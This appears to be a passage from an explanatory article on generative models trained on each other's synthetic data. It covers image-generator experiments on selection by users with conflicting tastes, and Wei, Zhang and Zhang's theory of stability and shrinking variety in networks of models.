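The team then used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Users of one preferred warm colours and users of the other cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half selected. The team then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected images, raising its selected share to 60%, and varied how much of its synthetic data each model took from the other.

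The extra selected images raised the warm model's average reward when it took no more than 30% of its synthetic data from the cool model, but lowered it in an otherwise comparable setting where that share was higher. The selected images then included many from a model with the opposite taste, so conflicting data explains the loss better than an echo like the one in the captions example. The cool model's average reward was close to or below zero when at least 40% of its synthetic data came from the warm model. When both models took much of their synthetic data from each other, neither produced many images that its users liked, and extra selection made little difference. As in two-stage selection, both groups of users select in turn from outputs that pass back and forth between the models, so conflicting tastes can largely cancel out.

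Both models settled after about 50 rounds, although neural networks do not satisfy the proofs' assumption of strong convexity. This suggests that the results may hold beyond the cases the proofs cover, at least when 50% of the data is real.

Selection may also seem to have no effect, as a test with two small language models showed. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but they improved on the other task's inputs. A developer who tested only the original tasks would have missed this improvement.

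### Networks of models

Many models now learn from several others. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, mention Microsoft's Phi-3, which relied heavily on text from larger language models. They describe such systems as a network in which each link shows how much of one model's synthetic data comes from another. Their theory leaves out selection of outputs, so it isolates the effects of sharing data.

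Wei and colleagues' stability result concerns small disturbances, such as an error that one model picks up and passes on. Each model multiplies a disturbance by a factor that grows with the model's share of synthetic data. If a disturbance passes around a ring of three models with factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 2, it returns at 80% of its original size and eventually dies out. If the last factor is 3, it returns 20% larger. Wei and colleagues prove that the network returns to its resting point if disturbances shrink overall. The guarantee fails if even one ring amplifies disturbances too much, however stable the rest of the network is. The proof assumes that a resting point exists and that each model's loss is strongly convex near it.

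Sharing data also makes models more alike. Suppose paintings make up 30% of one model's human data and 90% of another's. Each model trains half on its human data and half on the other model's outputs. With perfect learning, they settle at 50% and 70% paintings, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 20. In a network where links work equally in both directions and models copy their data accurately, the general limit is

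variety between models ≤ variety between their human datasets / (1 + λμ)².

Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to human data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. In the example, λ is 1 and μ is 2, so variety, which the paper measures as a variance, falls to a ninth. This limit holds without strong convexity if the models have settled.

Variety between models can fall while variety within one of them rises. In the example, the second model went from 90% paintings to 70%, so a user who uses only that model would see more variety. The loss matters to people who compare models and to developers who want a second model that doesn't share the first one's habits.

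Wei and colleagues tested four image generators in four networks. In the tests of variety, one generator had access to all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the others to only two or three each. The generators became more alike when they used more synthetic data and when the links between them were denser. Image quality also fell as the synthetic share rose. Generators that trained only on their own outputs stayed different from one another, but mainly because each developed its own errors, so differences between models are not always a sign of healthy variety.

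Other experiments suggest that using several distinct models can slow collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) retrained groups of small language models on their own outputs and found that the best number of different models rose with the number of rounds, up to the 20 rounds tested. But today's models may be too similar to provide much protection. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites evidence that different language models already give very similar answers to open-ended questions.
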